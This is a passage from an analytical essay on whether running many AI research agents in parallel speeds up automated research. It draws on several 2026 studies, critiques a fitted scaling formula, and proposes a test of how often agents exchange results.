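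Hambardzumyan and colleagues fit these results with a formula in which performance depends on the product of the logarithm of the number of agents and the logarithm of the time. According to the formula, matching what eight agents do in 72 hours would take about 1,400 agents in three hours and about 670,000 in one hour. Both figures are extrapolations far beyond the data, which stop at eight agents. The formula also can't be used to test for a minimum duration, because they chose a form in which enough agents reach a perfect score in any amount of time.

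Results conflict on whether parallel work helps with language-model training. *AutoScientists* attributes its improvements on a small training task to three teams that worked in parallel on the model's architecture, training schedule and optimizer. The seven improvements came from several directions, which suggests that at least some didn't have to be found in sequence. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four parallel agents brought no gain on a similar task, though they helped on the other three tasks. On one of these, a programming-contest problem, they raised the average best score by 21%, but the second half of the budget added only 1.2%.

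Such a plateau doesn't necessarily mean that parallel work has reached its limit. On another problem, a team whose agents periodically cleared their accumulated working history finished 15% ahead of parallel agents that kept theirs, perhaps because long histories were holding the latter back. Researchers testing group size could easily mistake this effect for a limit on parallel research.

How agents share results also matters. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) compares three ways of organizing agents that speed up programs for graphics chips. Agents that shared results and had specialized roles produced programs that ran in 1.9–27.5% less time than those from independent agents, and in 1.3–33.9% less time than those from agents that only shared results. The two upper figures imply that in at least one case, programs from agents that only shared results took at least about 10% longer to run than those from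 independent agents. One possible reason is that agents that see the same early results all pursue the same idea.

Parallel work can also help when the experiments are physical. In *ENPIRE* (2026), each AI agent controls a real robot and tests its own idea for training that robot, and agents copy successful methods from one another. Adding more pairs of agents and robots greatly reduced the time needed to find a reliable method, even though the individual robots moved no faster.

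These experiments vary the number of agents, but the bandit theorems concern how often agents see results. A direct test would fix the number of agents and the total number of experiments, then let different groups exchange results once, twice, four times and so on. Most of the benefit should come from the first few exchanges if AI research resembles choosing from a fixed list, but performance should keep improving with more frequent exchanges if research is a long series of steps that each depend on earlier results.
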